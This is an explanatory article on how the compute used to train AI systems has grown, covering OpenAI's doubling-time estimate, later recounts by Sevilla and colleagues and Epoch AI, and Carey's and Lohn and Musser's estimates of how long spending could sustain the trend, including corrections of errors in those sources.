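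### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019 Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the data back to 1959. They added about ten older systems, beginning with the perceptron, an early neural network. Others included NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text; TD-Gammon, which played backgammon; and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits. Training compute for these older systems doubled about every two years up to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

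OpenAI used the same methods as before and, where possible, rebuilt the old models in software to count their operations. But many of the papers left out hardware details, and computer designs varied more, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. This is accurate enough over such a long period. A doubling every two years for 53 years is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and an error of a factor of ten at one end would change the doubling time only to 1.8 or 2.3 years.

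The addendum found little sign of the booms and "AI winters" that historians describe, in which funding for AI surged and collapsed. But it counted only systems that learn from data, so it left out expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), which attracted much of the investment in the earlier period.

OpenAI suggested that computation grew slowly before 2012 because of limits on the available computers and on researchers' willingness to spend, but added that the data alone couldn't support a strong conclusion. Price trends also leave the explanation uncertain, because different estimates imply opposite changes in spending. Spending on a notable training run rose about 12-fold between 1959 and 2012 if FLOPS per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years, AI Impacts' preferred long-run estimate, but fell by a factor of about 400 if computing per dollar grew tenfold every five years,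 as the records based on MIPS suggest.

The addendum added only older systems to the data. Hao noticed that the graph still left out the language models BERT and GPT-2 and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, all from 2018 and 2019. The graph therefore couldn't show whether growth had continued at the old pace since AlphaZero, and a later count showed that growth had slowed sharply.

### What a line through the largest runs can show

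The data shows that some developers used vastly more computation in 2017 than anyone had used for a comparable result in 2012, and that better chips account for only a small part of the increase. It is weaker evidence of a steady rate that a forecaster could extend. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) advises against fitting trends to record-setting runs, because a few exceptional projects can dominate the result. OpenAI's sample includes runs that set no record, such as DQN, but it has the same weakness. The effect of an exceptional run also depends on where it falls in the series. AlphaGo Zero makes OpenAI's trend steeper because it comes near the end. In Sevilla and colleagues' series of record-setting runs from 2015 to 2022, AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master make the trend flatter, because they come early and later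 systems took years to catch up.

Because the count requires published information, it also misses unpublished training runs. OpenAI thought that companies might already be training models as large as AlphaGo Zero for use in their products. Such runs could have been larger than any in the graph, and a change in what companies chose to publish could look like a change in how much computation they used.

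Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the data covers only the best-funded projects. If progress depends on what the richest team can do, this is the right group to follow, but the data reveals little about the computation available to a typical talented researcher. Garfinkel also questioned the common view that the trend was a reason to expect very capable AI sooner. If computation had been growing faster than people realized, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. Garfinkel noted that in other fields, people usually treat rapidly rising research inputs as a bad sign for future progress.

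OpenAI counted operations, and its only cost figure was a rough purchase price for the hardware behind the largest runs. To estimate spending over time, a reader has to divide each operation count by a figure for FLOP per dollar. The estimated cost of the same training run can be 30 times higher at the 2018 rental price of a TPU than at the purchase price of the cheapest GPU.

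## Later counts of training computation

OpenAI's graph ends in December 2017. Researchers who added later systems found that the largest training runs soon fell well below the graph's trend line. They also found that training compute had doubled every five to six months since about 2012, rather than every 3.4 months.

### The runs that fell below the line

Alex Lyzhov added recent ambitious systems to OpenAI's graph in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021). The computation used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021.

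The largest of the new systems was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020. Training it took about 3 x 10^23 FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues, summarizing Lyzhov's result, put this at 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's training compute. The ratio is 1.9 if AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, as Carey reports. With either ratio, training compute less than doubled in the 31 months between the two systems, while under OpenAI's trend it would have doubled nine times.

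Lyzhov estimated the other systems mostly from the number of chips and the training time, assuming 33% utilization:

| System | Purpose | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Playing StarCraft | 2.0 x 10^23 |
| Meena | Conversation | 1.8 x 10^23 |
| Image GPT, largest version | Generating images | 3.3 x 10^22 |
| GShard, dense version | Translation | 2.6 x 10^22 |
| BigGAN | Generating images | 3 x 10^21 |
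| GShard, 600-billion-parameter version | Translation | 2.4 x 10^21 |
| AlphaFold | Predicting protein structures | 1 x 10^20 |

Lyzhov thought an experiment on the trend line would have needed roughly 100 times as much computation as GPT-3. That estimate was probably low. Doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaZero, the lower of OpenAI's last two data points, gives 1.3 x 10^26 FLOP by April 2021, more than 400 times GPT-3's total.

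Lyzhov's estimate for AlphaStar was wrong, and the discussion under the post shows how widely such estimates can vary. An earlier calculation, which assumed 600 agents (separate copies of the program) each training for 14 days on 16 of Google's TPUs, had given 2.4 x 10^24 FLOP, 12 times Lyzhov's figure. A reader noted that this would put AlphaStar roughly on OpenAI's line. Lyzhov replied that the earlier calculation was probably based on a misreading of DeepMind's blog post, since the 14 days seemed to cover all the agents together. Lyzhov had used a later paper on AlphaStar, with 12 agents training for 44 days on 32 TPUs each. Another reader then noticed that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards, which hold several chips, and corrected Lyzhov's figure to 6 x 10^22 FLOP.

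The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 40. The correction strengthens Lyzhov's conclusion, but if the highest figure had been right, there would have been little sign of a slowdown up to AlphaStar.

### A larger sample

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many as in OpenAI's main graph. To qualify, a system had to learn, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, which usually meant more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an especially important advance, or use in a notable setting. These criteria are hard to apply to new work, so the researchers relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards.

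They estimated training computation with OpenAI's two methods and counted only the final training run. They left out five systems that used far less computation than others of their time, often in unusual areas such as poker. To calculate confidence intervals, they resampled the data 1,000 times and multiplied each estimate by a random number between a half and two to allow for errors.

Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. Starting the later period in 2012 gives nearly the same doubling time, 5.7 months.

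Sevilla and colleagues also suggested that large-scale systems formed a separate trend, which began in late 2015 with AlphaGo. A few companies trained these systems with 10 to 100 times more computation than the rest of the field used. The computation used to train large-scale systems then doubled only every 9.9 months, although this estimate is based on just 16 systems.

### From 3.4 months to 5.7

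To find out why their result differed from OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues refitted the trend to the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, and then to the years after.

| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | Without large-scale systems | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2 to 7.8 |
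| December 2017 to February 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | Without large-scale systems | 47 | 4.2 | 3.1 to 6.0 |
| Whole period | All | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.8 |
| Whole period | Without large-scale systems | 72 | 5.7 | 5.0 to 6.8 |

Over OpenAI's own period, a sample twice as large gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Adding the later years lengthens it by another two months. Growth falls from 1.06 to 0.98 orders of magnitude per year with the different choice of systems, and then to 0.63 with the longer period. The choice of systems therefore accounts for about a fifth of the difference in growth rate, and the later years for about four fifths.

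Training compute doubled every 3.7 months in the first period and every 4.5 months in the second, but every 5.7 months over the whole period. The overall doubling time is longer than either because the two fitted lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 x 10^19, some 20 times lower. If the second line had started where the first ended, the overall doubling time would have been about 4.1 months. Most of the difference between 3.7 and 5.7 months therefore comes from the drop between the lines, and only a little from slower growth after 2017.

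The drop comes partly from which systems are in the sample. Seven of the 31 systems in OpenAI's period were large-scale, and all of them came in the last two and a half years of that period, which raised the end of the first line. Without them, the drop is only about fivefold.

Leaving out the large-scale systems also lengthens the doubling time within OpenAI's period, from 3.7 months to 4.5. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that either the later years or the separation of large-scale systems was enough to explain the difference from OpenAI. This slightly overstates the second explanation, which closes only about half of the gap between the growth rates for doubling times of 3.7 and 5.7 months. Nor is it a further cause alongside the other two, because over the whole period the doubling time is 5.7 months with or without the large-scale systems. These systems affect OpenAI's result mainly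 because its data stops just after they appear.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat the large-scale systems as a separate trend, arguing that this better predicted what happened after 2017 and that these projects had much larger budgets. But they picked out the systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and said they weren't confident in the distinction. Moving the threshold changes the results only slightly.

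The intervals may matter more than any of these explanations. Even with 31 systems, the interval for the doubling time in OpenAI's period runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes both 3.4 and 5.7. With half as many systems, OpenAI had good evidence of very fast growth, but not enough to tell whether computation doubled every three or four months or every six.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated how quickly training computation doubled among record-setting runs from 2016 to 2022. With AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master included, the doubling time is 8.5 months in their table but about a year in their text. Without those two models, it is 7.5 months, and the trend line fits the data much better.

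### The growth rate since 2020

Epoch AI repeated the count in 2024 with three times as many estimates. Training compute for notable systems had grown 4.1x a year since 2010, almost exactly the rate that Sevilla and colleagues had found. For frontier systems, which Epoch AI defined as those among the ten largest to date at release, growth had slowed in about 2018, to 4.2x a year without the two AlphaGo systems and 3.3x with them.

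Epoch AI tentatively suggested that developers could scale up quickly before 2018, once they saw that it worked, because their experiments were small relative to the available hardware. On this explanation, going beyond about 10^22 FLOP took longer because it required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. This fits OpenAI's account, in which researchers had only recently learned to use many chips at once. Sevilla and colleagues listed other possible causes of the slower growth in large-scale systems, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, limited budgets, and undisclosed large models.

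As a check, Epoch AI projected training compute from GPT-3 at growth rates of 4x and 5x a year. The table adds the same projection at OpenAI's rate.

| | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 4x a year | 1 x 10^25 | 4 x 10^25 |
| Growth of 5x a year | 3 x 10^25 | 8 x 10^25 |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 3 x 10^26 | 2 x 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's estimate for the system | 2 x 10^25 | 5 x 10^25 |

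Projecting forward from GPT-3 at OpenAI's rate overestimates training computation by a factor of about 15 in the first case and 40 in the second. These factors exclude the shortfall from OpenAI's trend that had already built up by 2020, because the projection starts from GPT-3.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. That growth is slightly faster than the trend Sevilla and colleagues found for the whole field, and much faster than the one they found for large-scale systems. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 x 10^26 FLOP, some 1,700 times as much as GPT-3's.

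These doubling times look fairly similar, but the differences compound quickly:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012 to 2017 | 11.5x | 200,000x |
| 3.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues, same period | 9.5x | 76,000x |
| 5.2 months | Epoch AI, since 2020 | 5x | 3,000x |
| 6 months | Rounded figure for 2010 to 2022 | 4x | 1,000x |
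| 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale systems | 2.3x | 67x |

A forecaster who used OpenAI's rate when the correct doubling time was six months would be wrong by a factor of 200 after five years. The error would reach a factor of 9.4, the size of Cotra's whole correction to her 2020 hardware estimate, in a little over two years.

### Estimates from outside the laboratories

OpenAI worked from papers that often listed the hardware and the training time. For some systems it had more specific information because it had spoken to an author or done the work itself. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two, but warned that information on commercial systems was scarcer and that some papers omitted the training time. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that laboratories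 now generally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. The figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are Epoch AI's own estimates, so its check on the growth rate compares a projection with other outside estimates rather than disclosed totals.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training, and that outside estimates have typically been too high. This figure includes the later stages of training as well as the initial one, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong.

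In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov compared the announcement with an earlier guess that Anthropic had trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 x 10^26 FLOP. A standard formula for language models reproduces this number:

operations = 6 x active parameters x training tokens

Active parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word). The factor of 6 is the 2 x 3 from OpenAI's formula, because each active parameter takes part in about one multiply-add per token. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 7.8 x 10^13 tokens in total, which gives 3.0 x 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's post, Nesov guessed 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 x 10^25 operations.

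The estimate fell by a factor of four, although neither assumption changed by much more than a factor of two. Anthropic had not published either number, and Nesov had inferred the size of the model partly from its price and a likely profit margin. For AlexNet, by contrast, OpenAI could calculate the total from published details in two ways, and the results were within 7% of each other.

Kaplan's statement doesn't give a total for any one model, and "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov thought the largest Claude models of 2026 could well have used more than 10^26. The statement also covers only one company. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If that is right, outside estimates may be more accurate for other laboratories.

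Counts of training computation also depend on what is included in a training run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments and for generating synthetic data as well as for training. OpenAI's total for AlphaGo Zero included the self-play games that produced its training data. If a laboratory now has one model write training data for another and counts only the second model's run, its total isn't comparable with OpenAI's total for AlphaGo Zero.

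If outsiders overestimated every system by the same factor, the growth rate would still be right. If their overestimates grew as laboratories became more secretive, growth would look faster than it was. For example, if the estimates for 2020 were accurate and those for 2026 were four times too high, apparent growth of 5x a year would really be 4x, at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The effect on Epoch AI's trend is probably smaller, because Anthropic is only one of the developers in it. The gap between OpenAI's 2018 rate and actual growth afterwards would also be wider than it appears.

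## Calculations of how long spending could sustain the trend

OpenAI found that training compute was doubling every few months, and AI Impacts found that price-performance took years to double. If both trends continue, the largest training run gets more and more expensive until nobody will pay for it. The time left until then is

years left = log10(spending ceiling / present cost) / (growth of compute - growth of price-performance)

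with both growth rates in orders of magnitude per year. The numerator is the number of tenfold increases in cost that remain, and the denominator is how many of them happen each year. Suppose the largest run costs $10 million today and nobody would pay more than $10 billion, which leaves three tenfold increases. If compute grows by 1 order of magnitude a year and price-performance by 0.1, costs grow by 0.9 a year, and the trend can last another 3.3 years.

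The growth rates come from data, but the ceiling is a judgement about what a company or government would pay. Because the formula takes a logarithm, even a very high ceiling extends the trend by only a few years. OpenAI thought in 2018 that absolute limits were far away, since the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. But if the hardware behind the largest run cost $5 million, continuing OpenAI's trend would raise that cost to $1 trillion in 5.4 years if price-performance grew tenfold every twelve years, or in 6.5 years if it grew tenfold every four.

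### Carey's estimate

Carey made this calculation in July 2018, in a guest post for AI Impacts. It combines OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months with two AI Impacts estimates of how long price-performance takes to improve tenfold: four years on the long-run trend and twelve on the recent one. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in OpenAI's data, at $10 million, and capped spending at $200 billion for the US government and $20 billion for a large technology company.

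Carey concluded that the government could sustain the trend for 5 to 6 years and a company for 3.5 to 4.5. New hardware that made computation 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement, would add 3 to 4 years. The trend could continue for much more than a decade only if the economy grew tenfold or more every year, which Carey thought would presumably require massive economic gains from some extremely powerful AI.

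The $10 million comes from two rough estimates. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said that AlphaGo Zero trained on hardware costing as much as $35 million. DeepMind also used that hardware for other projects. Allowing for this and for running costs such as electricity, Carey estimated $10 million to $30 million. The second estimate starts from the price of renting the same computation from Google, which is also $35 million, by coincidence. Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of its cloud prices, which would put the final run at about $3 million and the whole project, including earlier experiments, at $3 million to $10 million.

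The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) derives the rental figure. In DeepMind's smaller experiment, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in 72 hours and spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. At 211 moves a game, this would have required 1,595 machines running throughout, each with four TPUs. Renting them at $6.50 per TPU per hour would cost about $3 million. The larger experiment had 29 million games and used a network with twice as many layers, so each move took about twice as long. With both changes, the estimated cost rises to $35 million.

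That estimate is probably too high. Google charged $6.50 for a unit containing four chips, so if DeepMind was counting single chips, the post overestimated the bill by a factor of four. The 1,860 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI counted would also cost less, about $5 million at Google's rental price and one-third utilization, before any internal discount. Carey's other estimate is probably too high as well. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that buying the hardware costs 10 to 100 times as much as the amortized cost of a run. By that ratio, AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost $0.35 million to $3.5 million. But even if the starting cost was only $1 million, the trend could last only about a year longer.

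Carey assumed that the US government could spend 1% of GDP on one AI project, since it had spent about that much on the Manhattan Project and NASA had received about 0.5% during the Apollo programme. (Cotra's report later used 1% of GDP as a ceiling too.) Carey described the 1% as peak spending, but the source he quotes divides three years of the Manhattan Project's costs by one year's GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the peak year at 0.4% of GDP for both projects. A ceiling of 0.4%, or $80 billion, would end the trend five or six months sooner. Carey also mentions that spending on all nuclear weapons was about 4.5% of GDP for several years. A ceiling that high would extend the trend by eight to ten months.

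Carey's $20 billion ceiling approximated the largest corporate research budgets, $22.6 billion at Amazon and $16.6 billion at Google. A company could therefore reach it only by spending its entire research budget on one project.

### An error in the footnotes

Carey's footnotes contain a mistake in units. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute takes 0.9689 years to grow tenfold, so it grows by 1/0.9689, or 1.032, orders of magnitude a year. Carey subtracted the growth of price-performance from 0.9689 instead of 1.032, and so underestimated how fast costs would grow.

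| | Carey | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Time for costs to grow tenfold | 1.13 to 1.39 years | 1.05 to 1.28 years |
| Time to reach $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| Time to reach $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| Extra time from 1,000 times cheaper hardware | 3.4 to 4.2 years | 3.2 to 3.8 years |

The lower figure in each range assumes that price-performance grows tenfold every twelve years, and the higher one that it does so every four.

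Another of Carey's footnotes shows the problem. After 3.7 years, when a company is supposed to reach its $20 billion limit, the largest run uses 7,025 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. On the twelve-year price trend, computation would cost about half as much by then, so the run would cost $34 billion.

Carey's conclusion still holds, because the correction shortens his estimates by only a few months. The correction is small partly by luck, since 0.9689 is very close to its reciprocal. If training compute had been doubling every six months, the same mistake would have made costs appear to grow three times too fast.

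The starting date affects the result more than the slip does. The formula uses AlphaGo Zero's cost, so the period starts in October 2017, nine months before Carey's post. With the corrected figures, a company would reach its limit between April 2021 and January 2022, and the US government between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. Carey called Brockman's prediction of five more years bold, since even a government could have sustained the trend for only about a year after that. The corrected figures put the cost of the largest run after five years at between $80 billion and $560 billion, so on the slower price trend the government would already have passed its limit.

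### What the remaining growth would buy

Carey also considered what AI developers could do with the computation before the money ran out. One milestone was enough computation to simulate a human brain for 18 years. A system with learning algorithms as efficient as a person's, and similar data and built-in knowledge, might learn to do what an 18-year-old can. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain, with a median of 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, 18 years takes about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach in 3.4 years. With the corrected figures, a company could only just afford this if prices followed the slower trend. But the estimates vary so widely that training AlphaGo Zero had already taken more computation than the lowest one implies, while the highest implies far more than developers could reach.

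AI systems also seemed to learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, or nearly 300 years of play at an hour per game. Simulating a brain for that long would require the trend to continue for another 14 months, at which point a company could not afford the computation but a government might. Carey thought that simulating the evolution of the brain would remain out of reach for decades. The childhood and evolution milestones resemble two of Cotra's later anchors.

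The trend therefore looked unsustainable to Carey, but fast enough to pass some important milestones before it ended. In a December 2018 guest post for AI Impacts, Ben Garfinkel put much more weight on the trend being unsustainable. OpenAI had presented it as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018, and Brockman had used it to argue that human-level AI might plausibly come soon. Garfinkel instead took the same data as a sign that each increase in computation had achieved less than people thought and that the growth couldn't last.

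For example, someone who assumed that training compute followed Moore's law would have attributed the progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero to about two and a half doublings. According to OpenAI's data, it took about 18, so each doubling had produced only a seventh as much progress as that person believed. Once spending stopped rising, training compute could grow only as fast as price-performance, about a quarter of its earlier rate even on AI Impacts' faster trend. Garfinkel expected that, without major changes, progress would slow fairly soon and that the field would by then have achieved less than people hoped.

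Garfinkel considered this the default reading, by analogy with fields such as drug development, where companies worry that spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new discoveries has stayed steady. But he acknowledged a counterargument resembling Carey's milestones. Faster growth would bring human-level AI closer if human-level AI requires a minimum amount of computation, if the trend reaches that amount before the money runs out, and if having that much computation is nearly enough to build such a system. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for all three conditions.

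The author of *On AI and Compute*, a forum essay from 2019, had at first taken OpenAI's data as evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought, and was struck that it had led others to "the exact opposite view". The essay represents the disagreement with a simple equation:

capability = compute x algorithms

If compute turns out to be higher than expected, then either algorithms are worse than expected or capability is higher. Garfinkel's argument assumes that people already had a good idea of AI's capability, so worse algorithms are the only remaining explanation. According to the essay, people could observe capability only roughly, so they could also partly raise their estimate of it. The essay also favored lower estimates of the brain's computation, between 10^13 and 10^16 FLOP/s, which would bring both of Carey's brain milestones within reach in the two and a half years the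 trend supposedly had left.

One commenter concluded more narrowly that forecasters who had extrapolated from visible progress without knowing how fast computation was growing should now expect human-level AI later. In the commenter's view, those who had started from the computation needed to match a brain had no reason to revise their forecasts unless they had assumed the growth would last longer than it could.

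### Lohn and Musser's projection

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated the exercise in a report also called *AI and Compute*. They first assumed computation would stay at its 2021 price. A petaflop/s-day took about 57 hours and cost about $450 on one of Google's third-generation TPUs running at its advertised maximum speed. The trend implied a training run of just over a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021, which would cost more than $450 million at that price.

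Lohn and Musser then compared the rising cost of training with the cost of expensive scientific projects. If the trend continued, a single training run would cost more than the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, by October 2022. By May 2023 it would cost more than finding the Higgs boson, estimated at $13.25 billion, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the GDP of the United States. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest.

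They also compared the trend with the Apollo programme, whose yearly cost they put at 2.2% of GDP, or about $450 billion at the time of their report. The trend would reach that amount in October 2024. But the Congressional Research Service, which they cite, gives 2.2% as Apollo's share of federal spending in its peak year and 0.4% as its share of GDP. The corrected benchmark is about $80 billion, which the trend would pass eight months earlier.

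To allow for falling prices, Lohn and Musser recalculated the date on which the cost of a run would pass US GDP:

| Compute per dollar | Date the cost passes US GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | June 2026 |
| Doubles every four years | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | May 2027 |

The dates are so close because each doubling of compute per dollar allows only one more doubling of training compute for the same money, and on the trend, training compute doubles every 3.4 months. Between the end of 2021 and June 2026, compute per dollar would double once if it doubled every four years, and about twice if it doubled every two. This explains most of the five-month and eleven-month delays. In the formula, training compute grows by 1.06 orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by 0.08 or 0.15, so the denominator barely changes. Lohn and Musser found that even if compute per dollar doubled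 every year, a run would cost more than US GDP before the end of the decade.

Lohn and Musser's evidence on prices was weak. They took the long-run trend from AI Impacts' 2015 survey, according to which compute per dollar had doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s and every three to five years in the previous decade. They thought much of the survey's data was outdated or dubious. Other evidence suggested that prices had stopped falling. Amazon's prices for renting GPUs hadn't changed since at least 2017, and on Google's cloud the A100 offered only 5% more single-precision speed per dollar than the older V100. Nvidia's newest chips could train models two to three times faster than those of 2017, but only by using less precise numbers, and Lohn and Musser thought this approach was close to its practical limits.

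Their other assumptions matter at least as much. The $450 figure is based on 100% utilization, although they considered 30% to 50% the most that developers could reach in practice. At those levels a run costs two to three times as much, which makes every date three to six months earlier.

The biggest uncertainty is the level of the trend line. Lohn and Musser's line gives a training run of 20,000 petaflop/s-days for May 2020, when GPT-3 came out. Doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero gives about a million, 50 times as much, probably because a line fitted to all of OpenAI's systems runs well below the largest of them. Starting from AlphaGo Zero would make all of Lohn and Musser's dates about 19 months earlier, a much larger change than the delay from any of their price assumptions.

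The calculations give very different costs for a training run on the trend in April 2021. Carey's method, with the error corrected, gives $20 billion on the slower price trend. Lyzhov, writing at about that time, estimated $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Lohn and Musser's figures imply roughly $90 million. Carey's trend has almost 40 times as much computation in that month as Lohn and Musser's, and Carey's price per petaflop/s-day is about six times as high.

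### Running out of chips

Lohn and Musser also applied the calculation to the supply of chips. They used Nvidia's share of GPU sales and the share of its revenue from data centres to estimate that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. If each chip lasts three years, by December 2025 a training run that followed the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. With ten times as many chips, this would happen in December 2026.

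They thought 35 million was probably a substantial overestimate. Data-centre chips cost more than gaming cards, so they make up a smaller share of Nvidia's chips than of its revenue. With a tenth as many chips, the trend would reach the supply limit about a year sooner. The limit also affects the price assumption, because a shortage makes chips more expensive. GPUs were selling for two to three times their retail price in 2021, and if AI developers had to pay such prices too, the trend would end another three to five months sooner.

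### A trend that had already broken

Both calculations give an upper limit on how long the trend could last, not a forecast of actual spending. A company that could raise $20 billion for a training run might well refuse to spend even $1 billion. Carey pointed out that the trend could end before these limits, for example if AI research proved less economically useful than investors expected.

The trend ended long before spending was due to reach these limits, as growth in the largest training runs slowed sharply around 2018. Lohn himself confirmed the slowdown in a 2023 analysis, which Epoch AI cites as finding slower growth after about 2017. Spending had not come close to the ceilings by then. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million, about the same as Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero and less than a thousandth of what Carey thought a company could pay.

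Lohn and Musser saw signs of this slowdown but described them inconsistently. Early in their report, they write that the 3.4-month doubling time had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. Later they note that GPT-3, at about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, fell well below their trend line. They also considered a planned trillion-parameter model, which Nvidia's researchers expected to need 42,000 petaflop/s-days. If a developer had released it in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend. They concluded that the slowdown might already have begun.

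Even with an end to the trend, large companies or governments could still afford to train models far larger than GPT-3. Lohn and Musser estimated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million, and that one nearly 600 times its size would cost more than $2 billion.

When growth is slower, it can also last much longer, and its duration depends heavily on hardware prices. The table uses Carey's starting cost of $10 million and ceiling of $200 billion.

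| Doubling time of training compute | Constant prices | Tenfold price-performance in 12 years | Tenfold price-performance in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 4.0 years | 4.4 years | 5.3 years |
| 6 months | 7.1 years | 8.3 years | 12.2 years |
| 9.9 months | 11.8 years | 15.3 years | 37 years |

If training computation doubles every 3.4 months, the choice between AI Impacts' two price trends changes the estimate of how long spending could sustain the trend by less than a year. If it doubles every 9.9 months, as Sevilla and colleagues found for large-scale systems, the choice changes the estimate by more than two decades. Lohn and Musser could ignore their poor price data only because they were testing such a fast trend.

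In 2022 Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with a six-month doubling time. In its pessimistic scenario, the price of computation takes 12 years to fall tenfold, specialized chips add very little, and the trend lasts about 8 years. In the middle scenario, the price takes 7 years to fall tenfold, specialized chips add about 3 years, and the trend lasts about 12. In the optimistic scenario, the price takes 4 years to fall tenfold, specialized chips add about 6 years, and the trend lasts about 18. These results match what the formula gives with Carey's starting cost and $200 billion ceiling once the error in units is corrected.

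Epoch AI gave these scenarios weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, and assumed that growth would then slow towards its older pace of one doubling about every 20 months. It compared the projected compute with Cotra's biological anchors. Without counting any improvement in algorithms, the largest runs would pass the lowest anchor in about 2030, the median one in 2046 (interval 2039 to 2060) and the highest in 2072. Epoch AI called these projections rather than predictions, partly because Moore's law might break down.

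The projection for 2025 was about 8 x 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of what xAI used for Grok 4 that year. Epoch AI had extended a single trend in training compute, which combines the effects of cheaper hardware and higher spending, while Cotra forecast the two separately.

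## How the biological anchors report set its hardware price forecast

Cotra's model describes future hardware prices with three numbers. A dollar buys 4 x 10^17 FLOP in 2025, the price of computation then halves every 2.5 years, and it stops falling once a dollar buys 10^24 FLOP. Reaching that ceiling requires a 2.5-million-fold improvement, or about 21 doublings. At a constant rate this would take 53 years, until 2078, but progress in the model slows as it approaches the ceiling.

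Cotra chose the 2.5-year figure by judgement, weighing a slow recent trend against a faster older one and allowing for expected changes in chip design.

### A compromise between two trends

In Part 4 of the report, *Timelines estimates and responses to objections*, Cotra compared two rates. Moore's law, which she described as a doubling every one to two years, had fitted growth reasonably well until the mid-2000s. From about 2008 to 2018, effective FLOP per dollar had doubled only every three to four years. Matthew Barnett's essay *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes her reasons for choosing a rate in between, and Hadshar quotes her further arguments about chip design. Together they make five steps:

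| Step | Factual basis | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | FLOP per dollar doubled every 3 to 4 years from 2008 to 2018 | Recent data is more informative, and the slowdown probably reflects diminishing returns in chip making |
| Older trend | Faster growth lasted much longer and survived changes of technology | A ten-year trend shouldn't be extended over a period several times as long |
| Nvidia's A100 | The chip was substantially more powerful than the V100 | This may fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 |
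| Specialized chips | Communication makes up an estimated 70% to 80% of a GPU's cost | Specialization will bring a one-time gain of about 6x within 5 to 10 years |
| New kinds of hardware | Some companies are working on optical computing | Something will eventually push FLOP per dollar past the limits of silicon |

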